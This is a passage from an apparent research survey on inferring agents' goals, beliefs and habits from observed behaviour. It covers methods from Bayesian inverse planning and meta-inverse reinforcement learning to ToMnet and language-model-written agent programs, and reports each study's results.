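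Finally, the observer has to know which part of the scene is the agent. If a ball rolls two cells to the left down a sloping floor, the formula gives a posterior of 0.98 that it wants the apple. One remedy is to add explanations that don't involve a goal. If an apple-seeker, a pear-seeker and an aimless walker are equally likely at first, then after two steps left the posterior is 0.75 for the apple-seeker, 0.24 for the aimless walker and 0.01 for the pear-seeker. In 2009, Baker and colleagues were working on a larger version of this idea that would compare models of intentional, animate and inanimate motion. In their published experiments, they told participants in the instructions that the dot was an agent.

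Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to identify the agent without being told which object it is, using one trained agent as a template for what agents are like. They trained one program to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and another to reach the lower-left edge. The observer program started with a copy of the food collector's networks. It then watched the edge-seeker and a randomly moving decoy on a grid, with no record of any actions.

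At each step the observer program predicted the next state of the grid, assuming an agent had acted. Its networks estimated where each action would lead and how much the agent would value the result. The program converted these values into action probabilities and averaged the predicted results using those probabilities. Training reduced the prediction errors, with a penalty for moving the networks far from the food collector's. The decoy's random moves are hard to predict this way, so the program should do best by modelling the edge-seeker.

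To test this, Kuhn and colleagues let the observer program play the edge game with the values it had learned. After 35 episodes it did far better than a random walk and approached the edge-seeker's score. This is a promising start on a neglected problem, but the test was easy because there was only one decoy, the whole grid was visible, and the researchers hand-picked a template with the same architecture as the agent. A random walker is also about the least agent-like decoy possible, and a ball rolling steadily downhill might have been harder to dismiss. They compared their program only with a random walk and the original agent, so it isn't clear how much the template helped.

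### Inferring beliefs along with goals

So far the agent has known where everything is. If it may be mistaken, the same step can support opposite conclusions about its goal, depending on what it believes. Suppose the agent can't see the ends of the corridor, and is equally likely to believe that the apple is on the left and the pear on the right, or the reverse. After one step left, the posterior probability that its goal is the apple is still 0.50. The observer can infer that the agent probably thinks its goal is on the left, but not which fruit that goal is. To learn more, the observer has to consider goals and beliefs together.

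Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied goal inference with a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves an office on a campus with three possible trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck but walks past it and around a building to look at the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

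The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying three probabilities and a prior:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

Percepts are what the agent sees, which the model computes from the agent's line of sight. Read backwards, the right-hand side describes an agent that starts with some beliefs and desires, sees part of the scene, updates its beliefs, and then chooses an action. A student who wanted Korean food most would have had no reason to walk around the building, and one who preferred Lebanese to Korean would have had no reason to turn back. Only a preference for Mexican food explains both the walk and the turn back.

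In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 versions of the story. The researchers compared the full model with two simplified ones and with a set of motion cues, such as whether the student was moving towards a truck.

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
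| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing beliefs from the model also made it worse at inferring desires, so an observer who only cares about the goal may still have to model what the agent believes. Similarly, the effort of walking matters because without it, a walk around the building would not be evidence of what the student wants.

The motion cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted five separate weights to those ratings. The 0.91 for desires comes from differences between types of story. The 73 stories fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions for single stories added almost nothing.

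In a second experiment, people knew what the agent liked but couldn't see where the food was. They had to infer the positions of three food carts from how the agent searched for them. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and no alternative exceeded 0.63. When the observer already knows the goal, behaviour can reveal facts about the world that only the agent can see.

### Agents that plan only part of the way

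The food-truck researchers made 78 stories but left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved like the agent in those five. Outside the laboratory, an observer can't leave out irrational behaviour. People forget their keys, take wrong turnings and start projects they can't finish, but someone watching can often tell what they were trying to do.

The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes in choosing an action, but it assumes that the agent knows the value of every action. An agent can also make a bad plan and follow it exactly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a maze where three coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one run, the agent spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It should have collected two other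 keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. An observer who assumes good planning would see opening that door as strong evidence that the agent didn't want the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume an agent that alternates between planning and acting:

1. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it will consider.
2. It searches for a way to its goal, usually trying the states that look closest first, until it finds one or the budget runs out.
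3. It carries out the plan it has, even if the plan stops short of the goal.
4. When the plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it searches again from where it is.

An agent that wants the blue gem but plans only a few steps ahead could easily open the first door, since the door is on the way and the shortage of keys only shows up several steps later. An agent that wants the red gem has no reason to open it. The failed plan is therefore evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, because the observer considers what a short-sighted agent would have tried rather than what would have worked.

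This assumption also reduces the computation the observer program needs. The program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It gives more weight to guesses that match the agent's next step and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

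In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals during ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL (here, the five-step procedure with the Boltzmann formula). In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and people changed their answer from the yellow gem to the blue one. Bayesian IRL's answer remained yellow, because random slips can explain an agent undoing its own steps.

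The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a run. The last column is for a version of Bayesian IRL that, unlike a real observer, received the runs in advance, so it could concentrate its planning on the states in them.

| Problem | Possible goals | Planning-limited agent | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, runs known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
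| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL was at chance level in the maze and the intrusion problem, mainly because its planning hadn't converged. The intrusion problem has about 10³⁰ states. On the taxi problem, which has only 125, ordinary Bayesian IRL did better than the new method. The results therefore depend as much on the computation needed for planning as on modelling mistakes. In the maze, the new method took 0.9 seconds per step on average and ordinary Bayesian IRL took 154. The new method also reached the right answer sooner. A quarter of the way through each run, it did better than even the version with advance knowledge on three of the four problems.

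The researchers generated the inefficient runs with the same kind of agent that their program assumes, which gave the program an advantage. On runs by five people, it was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, so its accuracy doesn't depend entirely on the agent matching its assumptions. The program still needs a finite list of goals.

### Goal recognition from imperfect demonstrations

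Researchers in AI planning call this task goal recognition. The observer is given a set of states, a set of actions, a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of observations, and must find the goal that makes the observations most likely. In Ramírez and Geffner's approach, introduced around 2010, the observer describes the environment in a formal planning language and uses an off-the-shelf planner to score each goal. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, these methods give longer plans exponentially lower probability and assume that the agent can always reach its goal, so they can't handle the agent stuck in the maze.

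Inverse planning also misses habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home either for a grocery shop to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. One morning they walk east. A planner rates the two destinations about equally likely, because walking east is efficient for both, but anyone who knew the person's habit would guess work.

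GRAIL uses policies learned from past behaviour instead of a planner. For each candidate goal, the observer collects demonstrations by an agent pursuing that goal and trains a policy to imitate them, using behaviour cloning, GAIL or AIRL. The observer then compares a new agent's actions with those each policy would have produced, and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. The observer therefore comes to expect any habits and inefficiencies in the demonstrations. Recognition requires no planning or rollouts, but Elhadad and colleagues note that the GAIL and AIRL versions need rollouts during training. A passive observer can use the behaviour cloning version because it doesn't need them.

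The researchers tested the park example on a small grid with two goals, giving the methods the first 20% to 40% of each run. All three versions of GRAIL always identified the right goal. GRAQL, an earlier method that learns a near-optimal policy for each goal by Q-learning, had F1-scores between 0.3 and 0.5. (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) The other results on the grid were more mixed. The table gives some of the F1-scores for agents that took the shortest path and for agents that made needless turns before every move.

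| Behaviour | Goals | Share of run seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

When the agent is efficient, there are few goals and only a small part of the run is observed, assuming optimality works well and imitation doesn't improve the results. GRAIL is clearly better when the agent is inefficient and there are many goals. These results are averages over ten small tasks whose scores varied widely, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Cloning needed only seven demonstrations per goal and about five seconds of training, compared with about 300 seconds for GRAQL. Cloning also did best on a simulated robot arm with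 noisy movements and four goals, after seeing 2% of each run.

GRAIL needs demonstrations labeled with their goals, a requirement these scores don't reflect. The observer must therefore already know what earlier agents wanted. The demonstrations also have to come from agents with the same habits as the new one. Someone else's walks to the shop would not reveal this person's fondness for the park. GRAIL needs a separate policy for every goal on the list, whereas inverse planning can evaluate a goal that nobody has been seen pursuing. Elhadad and colleagues did not test GRAIL in environments whose dynamics had changed.

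### Agent models written by language models

Most of the methods above require a person to write down the dynamics, the goals and the agent's possible beliefs. Language models can now do some of this. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LIRAS that starts from written instructions and pictures of an agent moving. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes one program describing the environment and another describing the agent, including its possible goals and beliefs. The language model also reads the pictures, one grid cell at a time. A program derived from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' then carries out the Bayesian inference.

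On the food-truck stories, LIRAS's answers had a correlation of 0.75 with people's desire ratings and 0.80 with their belief ratings. The hand-built model from 2017 had 0.91 and 0.78 on nearly the same set, so LIRAS was less accurate on desires but no worse on beliefs. When the language model wrote the same programs but answered the questions itself, without the Bayesian step, the correlations dropped to 0.19 and 0.03. OpenAI's o3, a larger model answering directly, reached 0.45 and 0.52. Both language models are old as of late 2026, and a current one might do much better unaided.

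LIRAS also responded to changes in the rules. When the agent in one maze walked up and turned right, people thought it was probably after gem B. When the instructions said that a key could open several doors, people considered gem A equally likely, because a key on the agent's route would now open both doors on the way to gem A. LIRAS made the same change, while the language models on their own still chose B. Across five versions of the maze game, the correlation between LIRAS's judgments and people's was between 0.74 and 0.79, about as high as the correlation between one half of the participants and the other. o3's correlation with people was slightly higher than LIRAS's in two of the five.

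The system still needs prior knowledge, which it gets from a language model and a written description. Ying and colleagues had to state the possible actions, the grid size, and rules such as one that stops agents from walking through buildings. The system rewrote its programs until they ran, which catches syntax errors but not a missing goal or a wrong rule. But an observer can read and check the programs, which is harder to do with a language model's direct answer.

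Grid worlds have few beliefs to consider. In a wildfire, whether someone leaves home may depend on what they think about the danger to their house, their family and the roads, and these beliefs affect one another. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) model evacuation decisions as the result of several such beliefs that change as news arrives. In earlier systems such as AutoToM, a language model proposes possible beliefs and estimates their probabilities. Chen, Cova and colleagues criticise these systems for treating beliefs as fixed and independent. Their own system uses a language model to supply evidence about each belief, and learns how the beliefs interact from people's recorded actions. They report significantly better predictions of what people did in several real disasters.

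Because nobody records beliefs during a fire, a variable labelled "my home is in danger" could fit the recorded actions just as well if it meant the opposite. Chen and colleagues use the language model's representation of the sentence to decide which of the two it means. The actions show that some hidden variable affects the decision, but its label comes from the language model.

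## Inferring the goals of many agents across episodes

The methods described so far mostly infer one agent's goal from that agent's own recorded behavior. A delivery robot that passes hundreds of pedestrians a day sees each person a few times at most. Their goals differ, and the surroundings change from one episode to the next. These conditions cause four problems for methods built for one agent.

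Maximum entropy IRL takes a lot of computation when there are many agents, because it solves a planning problem after every adjustment to the reward and starts from scratch for each new agent. If one fit takes a minute, a thousand agents take nearly 17 hours.

Another problem is the shortage of data. With ten runs from cell 3 of the corridor, nine of them to the apple, the gap between the two fruit weights settled at 2.2. With only one run, to the apple, the apple's share is 100%. No finite gap predicts a share of exactly 100%, so the weights keep growing for as long as the fitting continues.

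Layouts also change between episodes, so a reward attached to cell 0 is no use once the apple has moved to cell 6. The observer has to attach the reward to the apple, then plan again in the new layout before it can predict what the agent will do.

Finally, the weights for agent A describe only A, so to infer anything about a new agent B, the observer must assume something about how agents resemble one another.

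### The pooling problem

The simplest assumption is that all agents are alike, and it goes wrong quickly. Suppose agent A chooses between an apple and a pear in eight trials and picks the apple every time. If the observer starts with a uniform prior over A's probability of picking the apple, it should expect another apple with probability

(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

If A's tastes are no evidence about those of a new agent, B, the probability that B picks the apple is still 0.5. But a model that ignores which agent is choosing counts A's eight apples in eight trials as evidence about B, so it predicts 0.9 for B as well.

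The error gets worse once B acts. Suppose B picks the pear. The table compares three observers who have already watched A.

| What the observer assumes | B's first choice is the apple | After one pear, B picks the pear again |
|---|---|---|
| All agents are the same | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Agents have nothing in common | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agents come from one population | 0.50 | 0.996 |

The observer in the last row starts with two equally likely ideas about the population. Either half the agents always pick the apple and half always pick the pear, or everyone picks at random. Eight apples in a row have probability 1/2 under the first idea and 1/256 under the second, so after watching A the observer is 99% sure that agents are consistent. It still can't guess B's taste in advance, but because of what it learned from A, one choice is enough to reveal it.

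The probability of 0.5 for B's first choice assumes that the observer knows how common apple-lovers are. If the observer doesn't know, A's choices are weak evidence that apple-lovers are common. With perfectly consistent agents and a uniform prior over the share of apple-lovers, the probability for B rises to 0.67. It doesn't reach 0.9, because A's eight choices are evidence about only one agent.

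### Learning a population prior

Hierarchical Bayesian models do this kind of learning on two levels. Each agent has its own reward function, and a population prior says how common each reward function is. The observer is uncertain about both and updates both from the same data. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to IRL. In their main model each agent also has its own rationality parameter, so some agents can be more erratic than others. The simplest way to fit it is as follows:

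1. Draw a possible population prior at random.
2. Draw a reward function and a rationality parameter for each agent from it.
3. Plan for each agent, and use the Boltzmann formula to find the probability of the actions it took. *(This uses the dynamics.)*
4. Multiply these probabilities together across agents. The product is the weight of this draw.
5. Repeat many times and take weighted averages.

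The observer can do all of this passively if it knows the dynamics. If it doesn't, it can average over its beliefs about them, but finding the best policy is then generally much harder. The procedure is also inefficient, because a draw gets a high weight only if it suits every agent at once. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found it very inefficient with long demonstrations. They also tried a sampler that moves in small steps from one draw to the next, which did slightly better in an early test.

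They also called the Boltzmann formula awkward and hard to justify. In their alternative, the observer specifies how close to optimal it expects agents to be. It first infers each agent's policy, then favours the reward functions under which that policy is nearly optimal. This method made far better use of long demonstrations, but each sample took more computing time.

In their main test, they generated small random environments, drew each agent's reward function from a shared population, and recorded one 50-step run per agent. As the number of agents grew, the hierarchical model improved, while a flat model that assumed one reward function for everyone slowly got worse. This is the pooling problem again, but the test favored the hierarchical model, since the simulated agents came from the same kind of population that it assumes.

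Inference is also harder when the record doesn't show which agent produced each run. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods that sort runs into clusters, infer a reward function for each cluster, and repeat until the clusters and reward functions stop changing. They use a statistical tool called a Dirichlet process to infer the number of clusters from the data. The runs are grouped by goal rather than by agent, so two agents seeking apples would share a cluster, and the runs of one agent who changed goals would be split between clusters.

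The hierarchical approach suits problems with a few known objects and agents that act fairly sensibly, such as the infant-style tests in the next section. It is harder to use when the reward function is a neural network that takes images as input, because nobody knows how to choose a reasonable prior over its millions of parameters.

### Learning where to start

Meta-IRL learns from many earlier IRL problems how to solve the next one with less data. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the explicit prior with a good starting point. Their method, MandRIL, looks for starting parameters θ for the reward network such that a short adjustment is enough for any task:

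φ = θ − α ∇L(θ; a few demonstrations)

L is the maximum entropy IRL loss, which is low when the reward makes the demonstrations probable. α is a step size, and φ is the reward after the adjustment. Training picks the θ for which φ best explains other demonstrations of the same task, averaged over many tasks. Pooling would instead find the one reward that fits all the tasks best on average.

Xu and colleagues tested the difference in simulated houses, using 1,004 tasks for training. In each task, the agent either went to an object or place, or picked something up and took it elsewhere. The table gives success rates in houses not used for training, after five demonstrations of each new task.

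| Method | Pick up and move | Go to a place |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| IRL, starting from the average of all training tasks | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| IRL, starting from random parameters | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL before seeing the demonstrations | 4.3% | 34.6% |

On the harder task, starting from the average reward worked less well than learning from scratch. A reward that compromises between a thousand goals was apparently hard to adapt to any one of them. MandRIL's starting reward was almost useless by itself too, but it adapted well.

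The advantage depends on data being scarce. In a second set of tasks, with rearranged images of objects and terrain, MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, but ordinary IRL caught up at about 20. MandRIL also still has to plan. For every gradient step, in training and again for each new task, it computes the maximum entropy policy by dynamic programming, which requires the dynamics. In the house experiment, even the version that started from random parameters processed every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average. An observer who has seen only the demonstrator's path doesn't have all of these images.

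Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, drop the need for known dynamics. They give the reward network an extra input, m, called a context variable, which stands for whatever distinguishes one task from another. A second network reads a single demonstration and estimates m. In the corridor, m might turn out to be negative for apple-seekers and positive for pear-seekers, though nobody tells the networks to use it that way. Each round of training in their method, PEMIRL, goes roughly like this:

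1. Take a demonstration and estimate m from it.
2. Run a policy that receives m as an input. *(This uses the environment.)*
3. Train the reward to separate the policy's steps from the demonstrator's, as AIRL does, and improve the policy under that reward.
4. Train both the inference network and the reward so that m is recoverable from the policy's own runs.

The last step stops the networks from ignoring m and learning one reward for all agents. The demonstrations don't have to be sorted or labeled by task or agent, whereas MandRIL needs them grouped by task.

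In one test, the demonstrator moved to a new target in a maze with a barrier. The researchers then moved the barrier to the other side, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Method | Barrier unchanged | Barrier moved |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, one reward for all tasks | −18.2 | −29.1 |
| Policy copied with a context variable | −6.7 | −28.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | −9.0 |
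| Expert policy | −5.2 | −5.4 |

AIRL learned what Yu and colleagues call an "average" reward and failed in both columns. The copied policy was at least as good as PEMIRL until the barrier moved. PEMIRL's own policy also failed after the change, scoring −28.9. The −9.0 comes from a new policy trained on the inferred reward by trial and error in the changed maze.

PEMIRL therefore needs rollouts to learn how to infer rewards and, if the layout changes, needs more to find out how an agent with the inferred reward would behave. It needs no rollouts to infer the reward from a new demonstration. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the method to crowds in which each agent responds to how the others are distributed, and its training loop still generates rollouts with its own policy.

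### ToMnet

If an observer has records of enough agents, it can skip the reward function and learn to predict agents directly. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet on this principle. It has three parts:

- The character net reads past episodes of one agent. It turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together, to describe what this agent is generally like.
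- The mental state net reads the current episode so far, along with the character description, and produces a second list that describes the agent's present state of mind.
- The prediction net takes both lists and the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, which object it will end up taking, and where it will spend its time.

All three are trained together to make these predictions accurate. After training, a new agent requires only one quick pass through the network. This is called amortised inference because the optimisation is done once, in advance, and reused for every later agent.

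ToMnet's input includes the whole grid and every action the agent takes, with past episodes grouped by agent. The input doesn't include the agent's reward function, policy or name, and ToMnet never acts in the environment. Compared with IRL, this is close to passive observation, although the record must contain many agents.

Rabinowitz and colleagues started with agents that have no goals. Each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities. In one population, agents nearly always repeated a favourite action. In another, they spread their choices more evenly. If an observer sees a new agent step left once, the probability that it steps left next time is, by Bayes' rule, about 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. ToMnets trained on 1,000 agents from one population came close to the ideal predictions for that population but did worse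 on agents from a different one. A network trained on a mixture learned to account for both kinds of agent.

The next agents had goals. Each had its own reward for each of four objects, usually with one clear favourite, and planned its route perfectly. Given one full episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet could make sensible predictions about where the agent would go and what it would take in a new grid, with the walls and objects in new places. A version given only isolated moments from earlier episodes improved as the number of moments grew. With no past episodes, it still predicted that an agent would take the only object within reach.

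The researchers did not train ToMnet to output a reward function. But in a simple world with four possible favourite objects, when they limited the character description to two numbers, agents with the same favourite fell into the same region, even if the network was trained only to predict the next action. An observer could infer an agent's goal from its two numbers once someone had worked out which object each region corresponded to. With more complex agents, the researchers used a larger description and could see little structure in it until they added a penalty on how much information it could hold.

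A fifth of the agents also faced a very high penalty for moving, and they mostly took whatever was closest. ToMnet learned to take effort into account. If an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would choose orange again from any starting point. If an agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would take another nearby object, whatever its color.

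The more complex agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw a small area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and then tested on 120 new ones. It identified each new agent's type, and it also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't noticed. One group explored by following walls clockwise, and the other followed them anticlockwise.

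The best-known experiment concerns false beliefs. The agent had to visit a marked spot before taking its favourite object. When it got there, the four objects occasionally swapped places. If this happened outside the agent's small field of view, it carried on towards the old position, unaware of the change. ToMnet's input included the swap, so a network that assumed the agent had the same information would have predicted a change of course. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet instead learned that agents can act on false beliefs. They also trained it to state those beliefs explicitly.

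This is an impressive range of behaviour for one architecture. No one had to program the idea of a belief to get the false-belief result, though the model did have to be trained on agents that sometimes held false beliefs. The 40 agents in that test were also new only in a limited sense, because they had the same design, task and kinds of preference as the 40 in training.

### Practising in advance

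ToMnet gets its experience from other agents. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, let the observer generate its own. Before it sees any demonstration or reward, the observer practises in a simulator:

1. It picks a state that it has rarely visited and makes that its goal.
2. It tries to get there, and uses the results to improve its policy for reaching goals. *(This uses the environment.)*
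3. It trains an inference network to guess from a run which goal it was pursuing.

The third step needs no human labels, because the observer set the goals itself. It later watches a demonstrator, guesses the goal from one run, and heads there with the policy it already learned. It doesn't interact with the environment or update either network between watching and acting.

Guessing the goal correctly takes more than finding where the demonstrator spent most time. Under the maximum entropy model,

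P(goal | run) ∝ P(goal) × exp(reward of the run under that goal) / Z(goal)

where Z(goal) reflects how much reward a run would collect without trying. Suppose every route through a house crosses the hall, and few routes reach the cellar. A demonstrator spends five steps in the hall and three in the cellar. If the two goals have equal priors and each step at the goal earns 1, the exponentials are exp(5) for the hall and exp(3) for the cellar. Without Z, the hall gets a probability of 0.88. But suppose an aimless walker would spend four steps in the hall anyway and almost never reach the cellar. Dividing by Z leaves roughly exp(1) for the hall and exp(3) for the cellar, and now the cellar gets 0.88.

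Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method makes this correction, and that an earlier method, the forward-backward representation, can pick the wrong reward because it omits the correction. They then drew 2,000 goals, had an expert policy pursue each, and measured how much of the expert's reward the imitator earned after one demonstration. Their method did best in every environment, and the forward-backward method did worse even when trained on the expert's data.

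A single goal state can describe more than a place to reach. The researchers also tested demonstrators that made a simulated ant run forward, jump or flip. After they expanded the description of a goal to include the position and velocity of the ant's body, their method imitated these demonstrators better than rival methods did.

The scores measure imitation, so they are only indirect evidence that the inferred goals were right. The inference network is also trained only on the observer's own attempts, so applying it to a demonstrator assumes that the demonstrator pursues goals the way the observer does. That assumption is doubtful if one is a robot and the other is a person. The method also requires a simulator, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, so an observer who has only a fixed record can't use it.

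### Agents as short programs

Predicting many everyday routines, such as waiting for the green light at a crossing, doesn't require a theory of what the person wants. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as short computer programs that capture such routines. In its system, ROTE, a language model takes an agent's recent behaviour and writes many Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE then weights each program using Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short programs.

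The system assumes that each program picks a definite action and that the agent departs from it with a small probability, ε. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the expected action has probability 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. A program that predicts all 20 observed steps correctly is then about 2,000 times as probable as an equally short one that predicts 18. When two programs fit equally well, the system keeps both. For example, "walk left until you hit a wall" and "go to the apple" would share the probability until the apple moved.

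Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs for agents in a grid world, with routines ranging from patrolling to finding all the green blocks, and collected 100 runs of each. They also asked ten people to act out the same routines. ROTE predicted the actions of both the programs and the people better than behaviour cloning, AutoToM, and a language model answering directly, in some cases by up to 50%. In another test, ROTE was given 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and then predicted its next ten actions in a different layout, using the programs ROTE had already written. It was less accurate in the new layout but still beat the other methods.

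On average, ROTE predicted human actions about as well as 25 people did. It did better than they did on mechanical routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but much worse on agents pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The researchers suggest that a stronger language model may be needed, and theirs was a small one that is now well out of date. Their tests also favoured programs, since the people whose actions were being predicted were acting out scripts.

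ROTE needs no training population of its own and only a few observed steps from each agent. Generating the programs is slow, but running them is fast, so long predictions take little extra time. ROTE predicts actions. A program may contain a line about fetching toys, but Jha and colleagues tested whether the predicted actions were right, not whether the program identified a goal.

### Accuracy on new agents

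Doering and colleagues' pedestrian model returns explicit estimates of preferences and beliefs, and they tested it directly on new agents. They trained it on 2,040 episodes from 15 simulated pedestrians. For each prediction, they also gave it ten of the same pedestrian's earlier trajectories, to show general preferences, and five recent ones, to show whether the pedestrian had started avoiding a place.

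Halfway through a walk, the model picked the right one of 24 destinations 36.3% of the time for pedestrians it had trained on and 36.1% of the time for 15 new ones. By the end of the walk, the figures were 55.6% and 56.9%, so the model had evidently not just memorised the pedestrians it trained on. Always guessing a new pedestrian's most frequent destination was right 15.4% of the time.

Bayesian inverse planning did better on the new pedestrians, with 40.4% accuracy at the halfway point. The difference was much larger at the end of the walk. For the familiar pedestrians, inverse planning was right 93.1% of the time and the network less than 60%, even though the network had already seen where the pedestrian stopped. The network averages over all the steps of a path, which reduces the weight of the last one. Inverse planning had an unusual advantage here, because its formula assumes that pedestrians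 take nearly shortest paths and the simulator moves them that way. Still, an observer who knows the map and can list the destinations has little reason to train a network for this task.

The model estimated pedestrians' beliefs poorly. Its F1-score was 33% for the places that a pedestrian wrongly believed closed, and removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point. Preferences were easier to infer and mattered more to the model's predictions.

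The network needs the simulator's labels for preferences and beliefs only during training. Other recent observers also depend on such labels. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise intentions in a cooking game, such as going to pick up an onion, using the correct intentions supplied by the game. For real pedestrians, Doering and colleagues suggest replacing preference labels with the places people often visit, and belief labels with changes of route just after someone announces a closure. They haven't yet tested whether these substitutes are good enough.

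### What the training population has to provide

A trained ToMnet can infer a new agent's favourite object without dynamics, rollouts or planning, which IRL can't do. But ToMnet has requirements of its own, and the table lists what each method needs beforehand.

| Method | Before it meets the agent | For each new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayesian IRL | Dynamics, records of other agents | A run, dynamics, planning for many possible rewards |
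| MandRIL | Dynamics, demonstrations grouped by task | A few demonstrations, dynamics, up to 20 updates |
| PEMIRL | Rollouts, unsorted demonstrations | One demonstration, and rollouts to act in a new layout |
| ToMnet | Records of many agents, grouped by agent | A few past episodes |
| Contrastive goal inference | Rollouts in a simulator | One demonstration |
| ROTE | A pretrained language model | About 20 steps, time to write programs |
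| Doering and colleagues' model | Records with true preferences and beliefs | Ten earlier trajectories and five recent ones |

ToMnet leaves much of the planning work to the agents it observes. In its goal-seeking experiment, the agents planned their routes with full knowledge of the dynamics, and the network learned from thousands of their solutions. Real people and animals already plan their own behaviour, so an observer with a large enough log of it could train a ToMnet without any access to the environment, which is an advantage over IRL. But Rabinowitz and colleagues and Doering and colleagues both used simulated agents throughout, so neither study shows how large a log of real behaviour would have to be.

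The other drawback is that the training population must resemble the agents the observer meets later. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The resemblance needn't be perfect, since MandRIL also worked on images of objects it had never seen. But when these studies report success on new agents, those agents usually come from the same source as the training agents. ToMnet's new neural-network agents differed from the old ones only in the random numbers used to start their training. Doering and colleagues' new pedestrians had different preferences but walked around the same map by the same rules.

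Inverse planning also assumes that agents resemble its behavioural model, but a person wrote that assumption down. An observer who suspects that an agent is more erratic than usual can lower β and see whether the inferred goal changes. In a ToMnet the equivalent assumption is spread across the weights, and changing it requires retraining on a different population. The network also has no built-in way to signal that an agent is unlike any in its training population. After one step to the left, a ToMnet trained on the population with strong habits will predict another with probability near 0.96, even if the agent comes from the population where the correct probability is 0.25.

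For this reason, the most informative test of a many-agent model leaves a whole kind of agent out of training, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with their random agents. A test that leaves out only individuals of a kind included in training is easier to pass, and gives little evidence of how well the model would handle an unfamiliar kind.

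## A test of passive inference: the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet and related models were mostly tested on new agents of a kind they had already trained on. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) sets a harder test, in which the test episodes deliberately differ from the training episodes. A program watches short overhead animations of an agent, shown as a simple shape, moving around a grid, and has to judge which of two endings is more surprising. It can't act in the grid, question the agent or see a reward, so BIB tests passive observation.

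### Eight trials and two endings

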